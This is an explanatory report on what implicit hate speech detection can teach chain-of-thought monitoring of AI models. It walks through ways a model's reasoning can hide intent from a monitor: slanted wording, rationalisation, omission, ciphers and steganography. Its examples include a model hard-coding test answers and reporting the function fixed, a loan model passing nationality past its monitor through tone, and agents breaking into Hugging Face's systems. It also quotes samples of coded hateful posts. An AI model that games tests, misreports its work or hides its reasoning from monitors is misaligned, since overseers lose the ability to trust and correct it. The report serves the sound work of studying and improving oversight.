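# Lessons from coded-language detection for monitoring covert intent in model reasoning

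## What do coded language and the monitoring of model reasoning have in common?

Coded language is wording that carries a meaning some readers understand and others miss. People use it on social media when they expect moderators to delete open hostility, and researchers have been building classifiers to detect it for about a decade. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a newer practice, developers run automated checks for signs of misbehaviour on the reasoning that many current AI models write out before they answer or act. Both practices look for covert intent, an aim that shapes a text or an action but that the text does not openly state. It is unclear how far the lessons of the older field apply to the newer one, and most of the evidence is indirect.

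Two invented texts show the resemblance. The first is a post in a neighbourhood group: "Lovely street until the new families moved in. Funny how bicycles have learned to walk off by themselves." The second is the reasoning of a model that a programmer has asked to fix a date-conversion function: "The test file only calls this with five dates. The simplest option is to store the five expected results and return the matching one. Then the tests pass and I can report the function as fixed."

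The post calls the newcomers thieves, and the reasoning plans a fake repair. A keyword filter, which flags any text containing a word from a fixed list, passes both because the post has no slur or threat and the reasoning has no "cheat", "hack" or "sabotage". Lengthening the list helps little, since words like "families" and "return" also appear in thousands of harmless texts. Classifiers that learn from examples can do better than lists, but the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives "He's one of those people" as an example of a line that standard classifiers often miss.

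Either text could also be innocent, or nearly so. Some functions, for example, need to handle only five dates. A detector that flags every lookup table in a codebase is useless, so any measure of success has to include how the detector handles innocent cases as well as guilty ones.

### Why developers read a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This written working is its chain of thought (CoT). An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as browsing the internet or writing and running code, and continue from one step to the next without human intervention. A monitor is a person, classifier or language model that reads an AI system's reasoning, messages or actions and flags suspected misbehaviour. Monitors are now often language models, which *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill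 et al., 2026) describes as reviewing an agent's actions, its CoT or both. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use these monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which an overseer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a property of the system and the evidence it leaves, not of a particular monitor's accuracy, so a poor monitor can fail even on a very monitorable model.

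*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several research institutes, makes the fullest case for reading a model's reasoning. It gives two reasons to expect that a CoT will reveal something, termed necessity and propensity.

The need to write out reasoning comes from how the models compute. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which passes each token (a word or a piece of one) through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack. To use a result from a high layer in another long stretch of computation, the model must write text and read it back in at the bottom. The CoT therefore serves as working memory, and a plan that needs enough consecutive steps has to pass through it. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this text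 by default, because models learn from human text to use words roughly as humans do. This second claim describes present models, and the architecture does not guarantee it.

Propensity covers easier tasks, where a model could manage without writing out its reasoning but tends to do so anyway. Researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning just before doing it. A plausible explanation is that developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded, so the reasoning can contain things that training has removed from the answers, including an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues say they don't know how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on necessity and how much on propensity, which matters because a propensity can change.

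Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, like every other known method of oversight, misses some misbehaviour. A model can write harmless-looking steps while the incriminating part of the computation stays in its activations, the internal numbers that never become text. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore recommends CoT monitoring as one of several layers of defence.

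Monitoring the chain of thought (CoT) has been useful in practice. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025) found that monitors with access to the CoT outperform monitors that see only actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded in its own review that a CoT monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu et al., 2026) cites the incident as a reason to build better monitors.

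Since then the necessity argument has weakened somewhat. In tests that UK AISI published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models in the comparison had managed problems of up to about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Planning to sabotage a company over several days is a much larger task than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. Still, fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they grow more intelligent.

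### How to score a detector

Work on hateful posts and work on model reasoning use the same handful of measures. All of them start from four counts. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 texts, of which 100 carry covert intent ("guilty") and 900 do not ("innocent"):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

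The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of guilty texts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent texts that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Some papers instead report the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent texts that it doesn't flag, here 90%.

Human reviewers care about precision, the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly. Here it is 80 out of 170, or about 47%. More than half of the flags are false alarms, even though the detector correctly clears nine in ten innocent texts, because there are far more innocent texts than guilty ones.

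F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of the two is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR) = 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) ≈ 0.59

F1 does not count the 810 innocent texts that the detector correctly left unflagged, so two detectors with the same F1 can differ a good deal in how often they flag innocent texts.

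Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The table describes one threshold; a lower one would flag more guilty texts but also more innocent ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked guilty text scores higher than a randomly picked innocent one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the detector in the table could give only two scores, "flag" and "pass", the guilty text would score higher with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, the two would tie with probability 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.26, and the AUROC would be 0.72 + 0.26 / 2 = 0.85.

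The same counts yield 0.85, 0.80, 0.59 or 0.47, depending on the measure, so a claim that a detector "works" should name the measure. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) shows the gap on real posts. In every language studied, fully automatic moderation would either remove a lot of harmless material or leave up a substantial share of the hate. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were merely offensive, meaning they used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. The scores were still good enough to decide which posts a human reviewer should see first.

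A false alarm usually does more harm in moderating human speech than in monitoring a model. A platform that wrongly deletes a post has silenced someone, while a developer who wrongly flags a model's action can often just have the model try again. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with a high false positive rate is usable where retrying is easy. Flagging thresholds that would be intolerable for human speech may therefore be quite reasonable for a coding agent.

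### Where the two settings match, and where they part

The writer of the hostile post wants some readers to catch the hint and an overseer to miss it, and faces a penalty if the overseer catches it too. Much of this carries over to model reasoning, where the model is the writer and the monitor is the overseer. There is also a penalty for detection, since the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it to a person for review. In both settings, the overseer has to infer an aim from a text.

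The comparison is weaker when it comes to the intended reader. A code word is useful to a poster only if other people understand it. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a classification of coded expressions in human posts, separates aliases based on a visible attribute ("the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos) from nicknames based mainly on social convention. People learn these conventions from each other, and an outsider who collects enough posts can learn them the same way. A model's reasoning may have no reader except the model itself a few lines later. Nobody then has to be taught the code, so there may be no explanations or repeated uses for a researcher to learn it from. Messages between agents are closer to the human case because another agent has to understand them.

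The bicycle post expresses a view its writer already held, and a dozen other sentences would have expressed it equally well. A model that needs its CoT as working memory cannot change or drop incriminating steps as freely, because it may then be unable to carry out the plan. This is the monitor's main advantage over the content moderator, and it has held up fairly well. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats models' poor control over their wording as a reassuring limitation. In newer, less reassuring tests from UK AISI, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Those models were following an explicit instruction, whereas a poster who avoids a slur doesn't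 need one.

People pick up coded terms from one another because moderation penalises plain speech, whereas a model's odd wording comes from training. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), an article in Chinese, summarises a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who has spent much time reading the reasoning of leading models. Words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more frequent in the CoT as training went on. Schoen estimates that they had something near their English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to pin down. Coded hate speech also uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways, but Schoen's explanation for the model's wording is almost the reverse. Nothing in training pressed the reasoning to stay in standard English, so it slid into shorthand. If that is right, strange vocabulary is weak evidence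 of concealment in a CoT but fairly good evidence in a forum with strict moderators.

### Has anyone tried the transfer?

No published study appears to have run a detector built for implicit hate speech or dog whistles on reasoning traces. The closest tests use guard models, which are classifiers trained to spot harmful content in users' requests to a chatbot and in its answers.

*ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six moderation tools on 800 final answers and 800 reasoning traces from four commercial models. Three safety experts labelled the texts, about half of which were unsafe. In the results published for three of the four models, every tool did worse on the reasoning than on the answers, but the size of the drop varied widely. LlamaGuard-1's F1 score fell from 42.1 on Grok 3's answers to 6.9 on its reasoning, while LlamaGuard-3's score on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by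 only 0.2 points, from an already poor 29.7.

Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, attribute such losses to the way reasoning mixes safe and unsafe passages and often mentions harmful topics for harmless reasons. How a sentence should be read can also depend on what the model does next. A line noting that an activity is illegal counts as real caution if the model then refuses, but as an empty disclaimer if the model goes on to help. A tool trained on short, finished answers has seen few such cases. Training on reasoning traces does seem to fix much of the problem. Li and colleagues trained small models on 7,000 labelled traces, and the best of them reached an F1 of 91.8 on their benchmark.

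Their target, however, was harmful content, such as usable instructions for making a weapon. Their labelling rules count a trace as safe if it deals with a harmless request, so the trace of the model that fakes the date function would be labelled safe.

Yan and colleagues studied behavior closer to covert intent. They assembled 15,971 reasoning traces in 11 categories, including sabotage, deception, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, as in the date example). They told four guard models and four general-purpose language models what to look for, then compared their scores, calculated as TPR × TNR × 100. The detector in the table above would score 72, and a coin toss would score 25.

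Given a specific description of the behaviour, the guards averaged 11, 21, 26 and 49, and the general-purpose models between 39 and 68. Three of the four guards did about as well as a coin flip or worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards, because the average includes categories they weren't designed for, such as instruction following, and because Yan and colleagues set one threshold per monitor for all categories. On the five safety categories alone, the guards averaged about 9 to 50 and the general-purpose models about 41 to 73, so the two better guards roughly matched the two weaker general-purpose models.

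Scores on single categories are even more erratic. The guard ShieldGemma-9B scored 81 on sabotage, ahead of two of the general-purpose models, although that category had only 137 traces. It scored 4 on reward hacking. Another guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, had the comparison's best reward-hacking score, 44, when the description named the specific trick, but scored 0 when the description was general. That last result is discouraging for detecting covert intent, because identifying the trick is most of the overseer's task.

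None of this shows how well a true coded-language detector would work on model reasoning. Guard models are trained mainly on openly harmful material, so a classifier trained on insinuation might be better at catching a model that never states its shortcut. It might equally fail, because its training data would contain only short posts about groups of people, not ten thousand words of reasoning about dates and test files.

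## In what ways can intent be present in a text but not stated?

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains hinting by considering a speaker who does not know whether the listener is cooperative or hostile. A hint lets a cooperative listener accept an offer but gives a hostile one too little to act on. Lee and Pinker call this the theory of the strategic speaker in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*. Earlier theories treated conversation as a joint effort to exchange information, which makes it hard to explain why people hint so much when a hint takes longer to say than a plain statement and the hearer may miss it.

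### The veiled bribe

The standard example is a driver whom a police officer has stopped for running a red light. A corrupt officer would take $50 to forget the matter, and an honest one would arrest anybody who offered it. The driver can say nothing, make the offer outright, or remark that "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here". Suppose that a ticket costs the driver $200, that an arrest costs $5,000 and that half of all officers are honest. (Only the $50 comes from Pinker and colleagues.)

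| | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Ticket, $200 | Ticket, $200 | $200 |
| Offer openly | Bribe, $50 | Arrest, $5,000 | $2,525 |
| Hint | Bribe, $50 | Ticket, $200 | $125 |

The hint has the lowest expected cost for almost any figures. Let q be the share of honest officers, and let c₀, c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the bribe, the ticket and the arrest. The expected cost is c₁ for silence, qc₁ + (1 − q)c₀ for the hint, and qc₂ + (1 − q)c₀ for the open offer. If c₀ < c₁ < c₂, the hint costs less than silence when any officers are corrupt, and less than the open offer when any are honest.

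This depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook: the corrupt officer has to act on vaguer wording than the honest one does. Pinker and colleagues also work through a version in which both kinds of officer react to wording in the same way. The probability p that an officer treats a remark as a bribe then rises in a straight line with its directness, and the driver's expected cost is

c₁ + p × [q(c₂ − c₁) − (1 − q)(c₁ − c₀)]

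The expression in square brackets does not depend on the wording. If it is positive, being more direct always raises the driver's cost, so the driver should keep quiet. If it is negative, the driver should be as blunt as possible. A hint is therefore never the best choice. The sign changes at q = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₂ − c₀), which is about 3% honest officers for the figures above.

An honest officer may understand a driver's hint at a bribe and still wait for plainer words before making an arrest. Innocent drivers sometimes say similar things, a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a failed arrest exposes the officer to a charge of false arrest. A corrupt officer has different worries, such as a sting operation, so there is little reason to expect the two officers to need equally plain words before they act.

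A hint can therefore succeed even when the overseer understands it, because the evidence is too weak for the overseer to risk acting on. If this carries over to monitoring, how well hints work depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Hints should work less well in a coding agent's reasoning than on a social media platform, since a false alarm usually does less harm to a developer than to a platform.

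The theory fits messages between agents better than it fits a chain of thought. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could understand each other's indirect messages while monitors often failed to flag them. When the only intended reader of a chain of thought is the model itself, the reader's cooperation is not in doubt, so the only strategic reason to be vague is the monitor.

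People also hint when no fine or arrest is at stake, and even when everyone understands the hint. Pinker and colleagues explain this by the effect on relationships. Almost everyone understands "Would you like to come up and see my etchings?", but after a refusal the two can go on as friends, because neither is sure how much the other has understood. An open proposition would remove that uncertainty. Nothing comparable is known to push a language model towards hints, so this part of the theory probably does not transfer. A related point does transfer, which is that an eavesdropper needs context to understand a hint but not an open statement. A monitor that receives a short excerpt of a long reasoning trace is in the same position.

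### One phrase, two audiences

Most people who hear a dog whistle do not notice a second meaning, whereas the honest officer understands the driver's hint but cannot prove it. *How dogwhistles work* (Henderson and McCready, 2018) defines dog whistles as expressions that send one message to an out-group and a second, often taboo or inflammatory, message to an in-group. A theory of dog whistles has to explain what kind of meaning the second message is, how some hearers recover it and how an expression acquires it.

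*Towards functional, agent-based models of dogwhistle communication* (Henderson and McCready, 2020) offers an account of how readers recover unstated intent. Its example is a reply about vaccines that Jill Stein, a 2016 US presidential candidate, wrote in an online question session. Stein objected to testing by agencies "tied to big pharma and the chemical industry". Most readers would take this as a complaint about corporations, but readers who know anti-vaccine writing would recognise a stock phrase. Henderson and McCready assume for the example that the signal was deliberate. They also note that Stein had affirmed that vaccines work, and could point to those statements when critics objected.

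In the model, listeners guess what sort of person is speaking from how such people usually talk. Every listener starts with a 40% probability that the speaker both distrusts corporations and opposes vaccines. In-group listeners give the association between such a speaker and the phrase "big pharma" a weight of 80, while naive outsiders give it a weight of 15. After hearing the phrase, in-group listeners raise the probability to 60%, as do outsiders who are familiar with the in-group's language, but naive outsiders raise it to only 42%.

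Henderson and McCready chose these inputs to show the mechanism and did not measure them in real audiences. In their model, a monitor would need to know who uses the phrase and how often. Nothing in the text is hidden from an outsider who knows this, and a moderator can learn it from public posts. But even the best-informed listener in the example reaches only 60% confidence, which is far too low for an overseer who needs to be sure.

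A dog whistle can also work without anyone decoding it. Saul's *Dogwhistles, political manipulation, and philosophy of language* divides dog whistles into overt and covert ones, either of which may be intentional or unintentional. According to the summary of Saul's view in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, a covert dog whistle brings certain attitudes to the hearer's mind without the hearer being aware of it. Unintentional and covert cases are relevant to language models, whose wording may influence a later step even if nothing in the system planned it.

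### Six forms in a model's reasoning

Researchers designed taxonomies of implicit hate speech to classify attacks on groups of people. For model reasoning, it is more useful to sort the forms of unstated intent by what a reader can see. In the earlier example, a model has to fix a date-conversion function but plans to store the five answers that the tests check instead. Its reasoning could leave that plan unstated in at least six ways.

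The wording may be slanted. If the reasoning describes a real algorithm as "heavy" and "fragile" and a lookup table as "clean", the tone already favors the lookup table. The wording may also be euphemistic or vague. "Handle the known inputs directly" describes the fake repair, but also plenty of honest code. According to *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, a person who speaks vaguely can take back the meaning if someone openly challenges it. A model rarely has to defend itself against such a challenge, but the same ambiguity makes the phrase hard for a monitor to flag.

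A rationalisation gives a harmless reason that did not drive the choice, for example that a lookup table will be easier for the team to maintain. An omission leaves the plan out of the text. For example, the model writes "I'll write the function now" in its reasoning and then puts a lookup table in the code.

The remaining two forms use a code. In ciphered reasoning, the model might write "Q the five, then K", where Q stands for storing the answers and K for reporting success. A reader can't understand this at first sight but can see that it is strange. With steganography, the reasoning would read like a sensible discussion of leap years, while something like the first letters of its sentences kept track of the stored answers.

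| Form | Is the text readable? | Can an outsider see that something is missing or concealed? | What does a reader need to recover the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted wording, dog whistle | Yes | Seldom from a single text | Knowledge of who uses the phrase, or similar texts to compare |
| Euphemism, vagueness | Yes | Sometimes, if the lack of detail is odd | Context, especially the task and what the model did next |
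| Rationalisation | Yes | Usually not, since it looks like a full explanation | A test of whether the stated reason made any difference |
| Ciphered reasoning | Partly or not at all | Yes | The key, or enough context to work it out |
| Steganography | Yes, but only the cover story | No, if the hiding is good | The decoding rule, and a reason to look for one |
| Omission | Yes | Only if the gap is obvious | Evidence from outside the text |

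How available each form is depends on the task. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, adopts a distinction from Emmons and colleagues between computation, a chain of thought that the model needs to reach its result, and rationalisation, one that it could have done without. When the chain of thought is a rationalisation, the model does not have to write down the considerations behind its answer.

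Storing five answers is simple enough that a model could decide to do it without writing anything down, so slant, rationalisation and omission are all possible. To hide a plan too long to work out that way, the model would have to use a cipher, steganography or wording vague enough to pass for something else. Schulz's safety argument therefore requires only that a model cannot do the dangerous part of its reasoning without the monitor catching it, not that the chain of thought is faithful in every respect. Steganography would undermine that argument, but an invented justification for a harmless choice does not.

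### The loan experiment

Real cases can be hard to place in the table. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge invented loan applications. Each application asked for $5,000 and gave the applicant's nationality, gender, age, income, expenses, occupation and education. The model first summarized the factors that mattered, then accepted or rejected the application based only on that summary. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers did not train further, served as the monitor. It rated from 0 to 10 how much the summary discussed or alluded to nationality, and a higher rating reduced the model's reward.

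The researchers built the data so that a model would score higher by using nationality. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, and reversed a random 30% of the labels. They then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Nationality therefore always predicted the label, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

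Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward for the final decision also shapes how the model writes the summary, produced a model that beat this ceiling. The monitor's average penalty fell below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues then swapped the nationality on the applications without changing anything else, including the labels. The model's score dropped sharply, which shows that nationality was causing its decisions, even though the deciding step had no access to the original application.

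The study's proposed training method, MONA, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how good it looks to an overseer. The model therefore earns no reward for passing hidden information from the summary to the deciding step. Models trained this way scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationality made no difference to their results.

One pair of summaries shows how the information got through. In both, the applicant is a 38-year-old teacher with a master's degree, an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, which leaves $355 a year. When the applicant was Welsh, the model wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and a stable profession. When she was English, it wrote that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration" and that someone should verify her employment history. Neither summary mentions or alludes to nationality,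 and a loan officer could have written either of them, so the slant is visible only when the two are compared.

### Is this steganography?

Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that learns to "steganographically encode reasoning to evade the monitor". By steganography they mean that an agent secretly encodes its reasoning while falsely seeming to follow the right process. They believe they were the first to show this happening in an LLM agent trained in a standard reinforcement learning set-up.

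Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, does not count this experiment or several others as steganography, defined there as covert writing that also hides the fact that it conceals anything. Karpov classifies the loan summaries as dog-whistling because they are legible text that conveys a sentiment, in this case a doubtful tone that anyone can read. Karpov also excludes the reward-hacking experiments of Baker and colleagues, in which the model invented reasons for skipping a test. Karpov calls this "gaslighting", and this report calls it rationalisation. Such text contains no hidden message to decode.

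The third disputed case is an experiment by Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. They penalized a model for using certain strings in its reasoning, and it learned to write substitutes. They call this steganographic reasoning because the model uses the encoded text to pass information to its later steps, still depends on that text to do the task, and writes it in a form the monitor effectively cannot read. Karpov answers that these are ordinary symbols with shifted meanings. If "R" has come to stand for "right", an overseer can stop the model and ask what "R" means. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, also say the case is not steganography, since a model that reasons in an encoded format without trying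 to look innocuous is not hiding that it uses a code.

Karpov seems right about the substitutes. They can evade a monitor that searches for fixed strings, but a person reading the trace would notice them, so they are much easier to detect than a message hidden in normal prose.

The loan case is less clear. Farquhar and colleagues ran a variant in which the deciding model was frozen, so it could not learn a private convention, and the summary writer still influenced it through the sentiment of the text. This supports calling the case dog-whistling, because slanted wording should work on a reader with no training in the code. However, they also found that in the ordinary training runs, a strategy needing little coordination between the two steps appeared first, and a better one that did need coordination later replaced it. By the end, the summaries probably carried something that an untrained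 reader would partly miss.

Karpov's criterion doesn't clearly exclude the loan summaries either. A single summary looks like a routine credit assessment, so it hides the fact that anything is concealed. Karpov also requires the hidden computation to depend on the exact text, so that a paraphrase might destroy it. A paraphrase that kept the figures but made the tone neutral would presumably also cut off the loan model's information about nationality.

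The summaries do not contain hidden reasoning. Schulz and colleagues distinguish steganographic messaging, in which a model hides information it already has, from steganographic reasoning, in which it works through a problem inside text that appears to be about something else. The loan model had read the applicant's nationality, so it had nothing to work out and only had to pass on one of two values, English or Welsh. This is at most a one-bit message, and calling it encoded reasoning overstates what the model did.

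The difference matters for judging how close models are to defeating CoT monitoring. Schulz and colleagues found that models learn messaging and openly encoded reasoning much more readily than steganographic reasoning, though they could learn that too when the cover task made hiding especially convenient. They add that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Consistent with this, Karpov found using prompting alone that leading models could hide a given sequence of digits in an innocent answer, but could not solve a problem and hide the working at the same time. Neither result establishes a permanent limit, and in theory no monitor could detect a good enough code.

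A strict definition may wrongly suggest that everything outside it is easy to catch. The loan model got past its monitor through tone alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) avoids the problem of labels by measuring how much more useful a text is to its intended receiver than to an overseer. In one test, the receiver got a plain reasoning trace and the overseer got a copy with some of the words in Rot13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The gap in usefulness grew smoothly with the share of words in cipher. Slanted summaries would presumably show a gap too. But the measure doesn't capture how easily a human reader would notice the concealment. Anyone would spot Rot13 immediately, while few would spot the slant in a summary.

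In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through its wording. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention an applicant's nationality before this training began, and that this habit shaped what it learned. A poster who swaps a slur for a code word is usually reacting to moderators, but the loan model hid nationality in the same way even when doing so reduced its reward. Its slanted wording is therefore good evidence that nationality influenced the decision, but poor evidence that the model was trying to fool the monitor.

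## How well do classifiers detect implicit hate speech?

Classifiers do fairly well on implicit hate speech that resembles their training data and worse on posts from other sources. The gap has narrowed since 2021, largely because the underlying language models have improved. A classifier can often label a post correctly from its topic or source alone, so it is less clear how much of a good score comes from detecting hints.

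### The Latent Hatred tweets

A common English test is the set of tweets that ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) published in *Latent Hatred*. To find hostility without slurs, they chose accounts likely to post it. They started with the eight largest ideological clusters in the Southern Poverty Law Center's list of US hate groups, including white nationalists, neo-Nazis and anti-Muslim groups. They then collected everything the three most-followed accounts in each cluster posted from 2015 to 2017, about 4.7 million tweets.

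The researchers kept tweets that contained at least one of the 25 words most typical of a cluster. They then dropped any tweet that an existing classifier rated offensive or that contained a term from two lists of slurs and swear words. A filter built on such lists would catch almost none of the remaining tweets. Crowd workers labelled a sample of these, marking 4,909 as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and 13,291 as neither. Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into six classes.

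| Class | What the tweet does | Share of implicit tweets | Missed by the best 2021 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casts the majority as the real victims of racism | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| Incitement | Flaunts the in-group's power or praises hate groups | 20.0% | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Ties a group to crime or terrorism, or denies history | 17.9% | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | Implies that a group is worth less | 13.6% | 12.3% |
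| Irony | Attacks a group through sarcasm or satire | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Implies harm or a loss of rights | 10.5% | 5.5% |

The last column may overstate how well the detector does on the bottom three classes. These classes were rare at first (the assistants found only 57 threatening tweets), so ElSherief and colleagues added more tweets, some of which an earlier classifier had picked out and the assistants had then checked. The researchers warned that tweets found this way may be easier to classify, and these three classes have the fewest misses.

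Each implicit tweet also comes with a plain statement of what it implies. Two annotators named the target group and completed a short sentence about what its members supposedly are or do. For a sarcastic tweet about where Black people thrive, one annotator gave the implication as "Black people can't survive without white people." Researchers can therefore test whether a system identifies what a tweet implies, as well as whether it flags the tweet.

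The baseline scores are now out of date. The best detector used BERT, a 2018 language model, which was fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. It reached an F1 of 70.4 at telling implicit hate from harmless tweets and 58.6 at identifying the class of implicit hate. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer that was not trained on these tweets, scored 55.2 on the detection task.

A much simpler classifier, based only on which words and short phrases a tweet contained, scored 64.4, just six points below BERT. Although the tweets were chosen for their lack of telltale words, vocabulary was evidently still quite informative, even without slurs.

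ElSherief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small text generator from 2019, to write the explanations. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap in wording on a scale of 0 to 100. Compared with the closer of the two human answers, GPT-2 scored 83.9 on the target group and 75.3 on the implied statement. However, BLEU does not measure meaning. For a tweet warning that white people would soon not be a majority anywhere, GPT-2 wrote that whites had been driven out of the country, while the annotator wrote that minorities want to take over the world. ElSherief and colleagues consider the two explanations complementary, but the difference matters a lot to a moderator because GPT-2's sentence leaves out whom the tweet accuses.

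They also read 100 of the hateful tweets that the detector had missed. Coded symbols, such as the triple brackets that antisemites put around names, appeared in 15%. In more of the misses, the hate came from how the tweet framed a person or group (25%) or from an implied link between two harmless clauses (19%), as in "I like him and he's white". So even a complete dictionary of code words would not have caught most of these tweets.

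The detector wrongly flagged many tweets containing words like "Jew" and "Black", and it associated any discussion of diversity with white grievance.

### Harmless posts that look hateful

Two other tests were designed partly to expose false alarms of this sort. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups. Roughly half the statements about each group are toxic and half are benign, so a classifier can't reliably tell them apart by the group's name. More than 98% of the statements contain no slur or swear word.

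ToxiGen used GPT-3 and a toxicity classifier together to generate 14,174 of its statements. At each step, the program chose the next token by giving equal weight to its probability under GPT-3 and the classifier's score for the sentence so far. It favoured words that made the classifier rate the sentence as benign when the prompt called for a toxic statement, and as toxic when the prompt called for a benign one. This produces toxic statements that the classifier misses and benign ones that it wrongly flags, both targeted at its particular weaknesses. Training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers by 7–19% on three datasets of human writing, so at least some of what they learned from machine-written text carried over.

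*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) borrows a method from software testing. It reports a separate score for each of 29 tests of narrow abilities, rather than one overall score. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless ones that closely resemble them. Most sentences come from templates in which the name of the group can be swapped. The figures below show the percentage of cases that each of four systems of the time labelled correctly.

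| Test | Correct label | BERT, version 1 | BERT, version 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred ("I hate [group]") | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implied insult | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Hateful phrase negated ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
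| Hateful phrase quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Perspective scores very well on the first row, but it wrongly flagged 96% of the sentences that negate a hateful phrase. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool, has a perfect score on neutral mentions because it flagged almost nothing. A test made up only of hateful posts would reveal the hate SiftNinja misses but not Perspective's false positives.

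HateCheck is a better test of false alarms than of coded language. Only 140 of its 3,728 cases are implied insults, and Röttger and colleagues left out humour and other material that their interviewees disagreed about.

### Shortcuts in the data

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue in *Implicitly Abusive Language* that most of the field's datasets let a classifier score well without learning to recognize implicit abuse. A random sample of social media contains little abuse, and most of it is explicit. Researchers who want implicit abuse therefore search for particular words, topics or forums, and a classifier can then predict the label from whatever they searched for.

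Their main example is SBIC, a collection of about 45,000 posts annotated for social bias. In it, 67% of the posts that mention women are abusive, as are 94% of those that mention Jews. A program that flagged every post containing the word "Jew" would be right 94% of the time on those posts without using anything else in the text.

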